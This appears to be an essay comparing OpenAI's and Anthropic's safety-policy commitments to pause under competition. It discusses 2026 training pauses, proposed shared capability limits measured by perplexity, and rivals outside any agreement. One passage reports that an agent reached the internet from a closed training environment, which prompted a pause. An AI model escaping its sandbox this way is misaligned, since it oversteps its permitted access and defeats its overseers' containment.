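
Anthropic commits to delay if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, or if it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Both commitments apply only to models that could replace its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. They don't cover what may be the most likely case, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless or secretive. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider pausing".

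| | OpenAI's clause | Anthropic's clauses |
|---|---|---|
| What evidence about rivals can do | Allow weaker safeguards | Commit the company to delay |
| If that evidence is unclear | The safeguards stay as they are | There is no commitment to delay |
| Check on the company | It must acknowledge the change publicly | The board and a separate oversight trust must approve if the comparison with rivals plays a major role |

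OpenAI's rule is better on this point because developers know little about their rivals' safeguards. When that information is missing, OpenAI's protections stay in place, but Anthropic is released from the stricter standard.

Anthropic's policy requires more candour. If the company justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with others, it must explain how the comparison affected its decision and what it did to encourage regulation. It must also admit when its own models pose a high risk in absolute terms. But the policy defines the comparison as being with "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Anthropic cannot avoid those risks, but the companies that make the systems could, and they could also call the risks from Claude unavoidable.

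In parts of both documents, the companies also judge how dangerous an ability is by comparing it with the technology of a fixed date. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice make a known biological weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021. For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic suggests a comparison with the best models of 2023. A rival's latest release therefore can't make a dangerous model look harmless by comparison, and can only affect what the company does about the danger.

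### OpenAI stops some of its training

On 18 August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said it was slowing model development while it overhauled its research and training systems (Reuters, *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*, 2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold (Hürriyet Daily News, *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*). Smaller runs and evaluations continued. Besides the attack, OpenAI cited tests suggesting that its forthcoming model Astra might have "critical" hacking ability.

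OpenAI announced another pause on 26 September, after a different agent reached the internet from a closed training environment. The pause covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's newest models, and any use of them with tools. Altman had also said that the company would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because much safety work remained.

OpenAI made these decisions even though no agreement bound its rivals to do the same, so it still had a choice despite competition. The concern about Astra is especially useful evidence because it shows that the company held back partly over a test result, not only after an accident.

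The pauses show less about how much competitive loss a developer can withstand. Altman and Brockman later said that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had already launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, and that demand for it was so high that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company short of computing power may lose less by pausing, since it can use some of the idle chips to serve customers. A year-long pause, or a pause by a company in fourth place, would be a much harder test.

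### The proposals for shared limits

People at rival laboratories had been asking since the summer for a way to slow down together. In June, The Decoder reported that OpenAI had suggested an international body able to slow AI development, days after Anthropic called for the option to pause. In July, nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies asked the US government to start planning for a coordinated slowdown, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive and senior scientists from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

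Setting a limit requires a metric, and in November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text after pre-training. He also published OpenAI's own results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him admitting that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Pachocki thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify the disclosure.

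On 30 November Altman and Brockman built on this in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people's abilities, and to pass each limit only after showing that they have enough safeguards. "We must make deliberate choices," they write, treating the pace as something people can control. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

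Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published Anthropic's own figures and wrote that he was "eager to collaborate". He calls perplexity an excellent research tool, but says a complete system would have to mitigate its drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A perplexity score does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns skills such as writing code and solving science problems.

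Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that among open-weight models with the same perplexity, general ability rose 52 per cent as fast as it did among the best open models, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the leading closed models behaved the same way, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov warns that the result may not carry over, particularly if a cap made developers put all their effort into the later stages of training.

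### Rivals who do not join

Platformer reports that some investors suspect the leading laboratories want a slowdown to entrench themselves. The suspicion is reasonable if the rules are expensive to follow, because rich companies can afford them more easily. But a cap on model capabilities restricts the leaders first and lets everyone else catch up.

The weakness of an agreement among the leading laboratories is that it does not bind other developers. If the leaders stop at a limit and the best developer outside the agreement is six months behind, they have about six months to work on safeguards before that developer reaches the limit and perhaps passes it. If the outside developer also publishes its weights, nobody can undo the release.

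The events of 2026 do not show what such a developer would do. Nobody has shown whether OpenAI's pauses led any rival to slow down or speed up, and a company gives up little by supporting a common limit until that limit delays one of its own products. The first real evidence would come from a developer that reached an agreed limit, lacked the required safeguards and waited while a developer outside the agreement overtook it.
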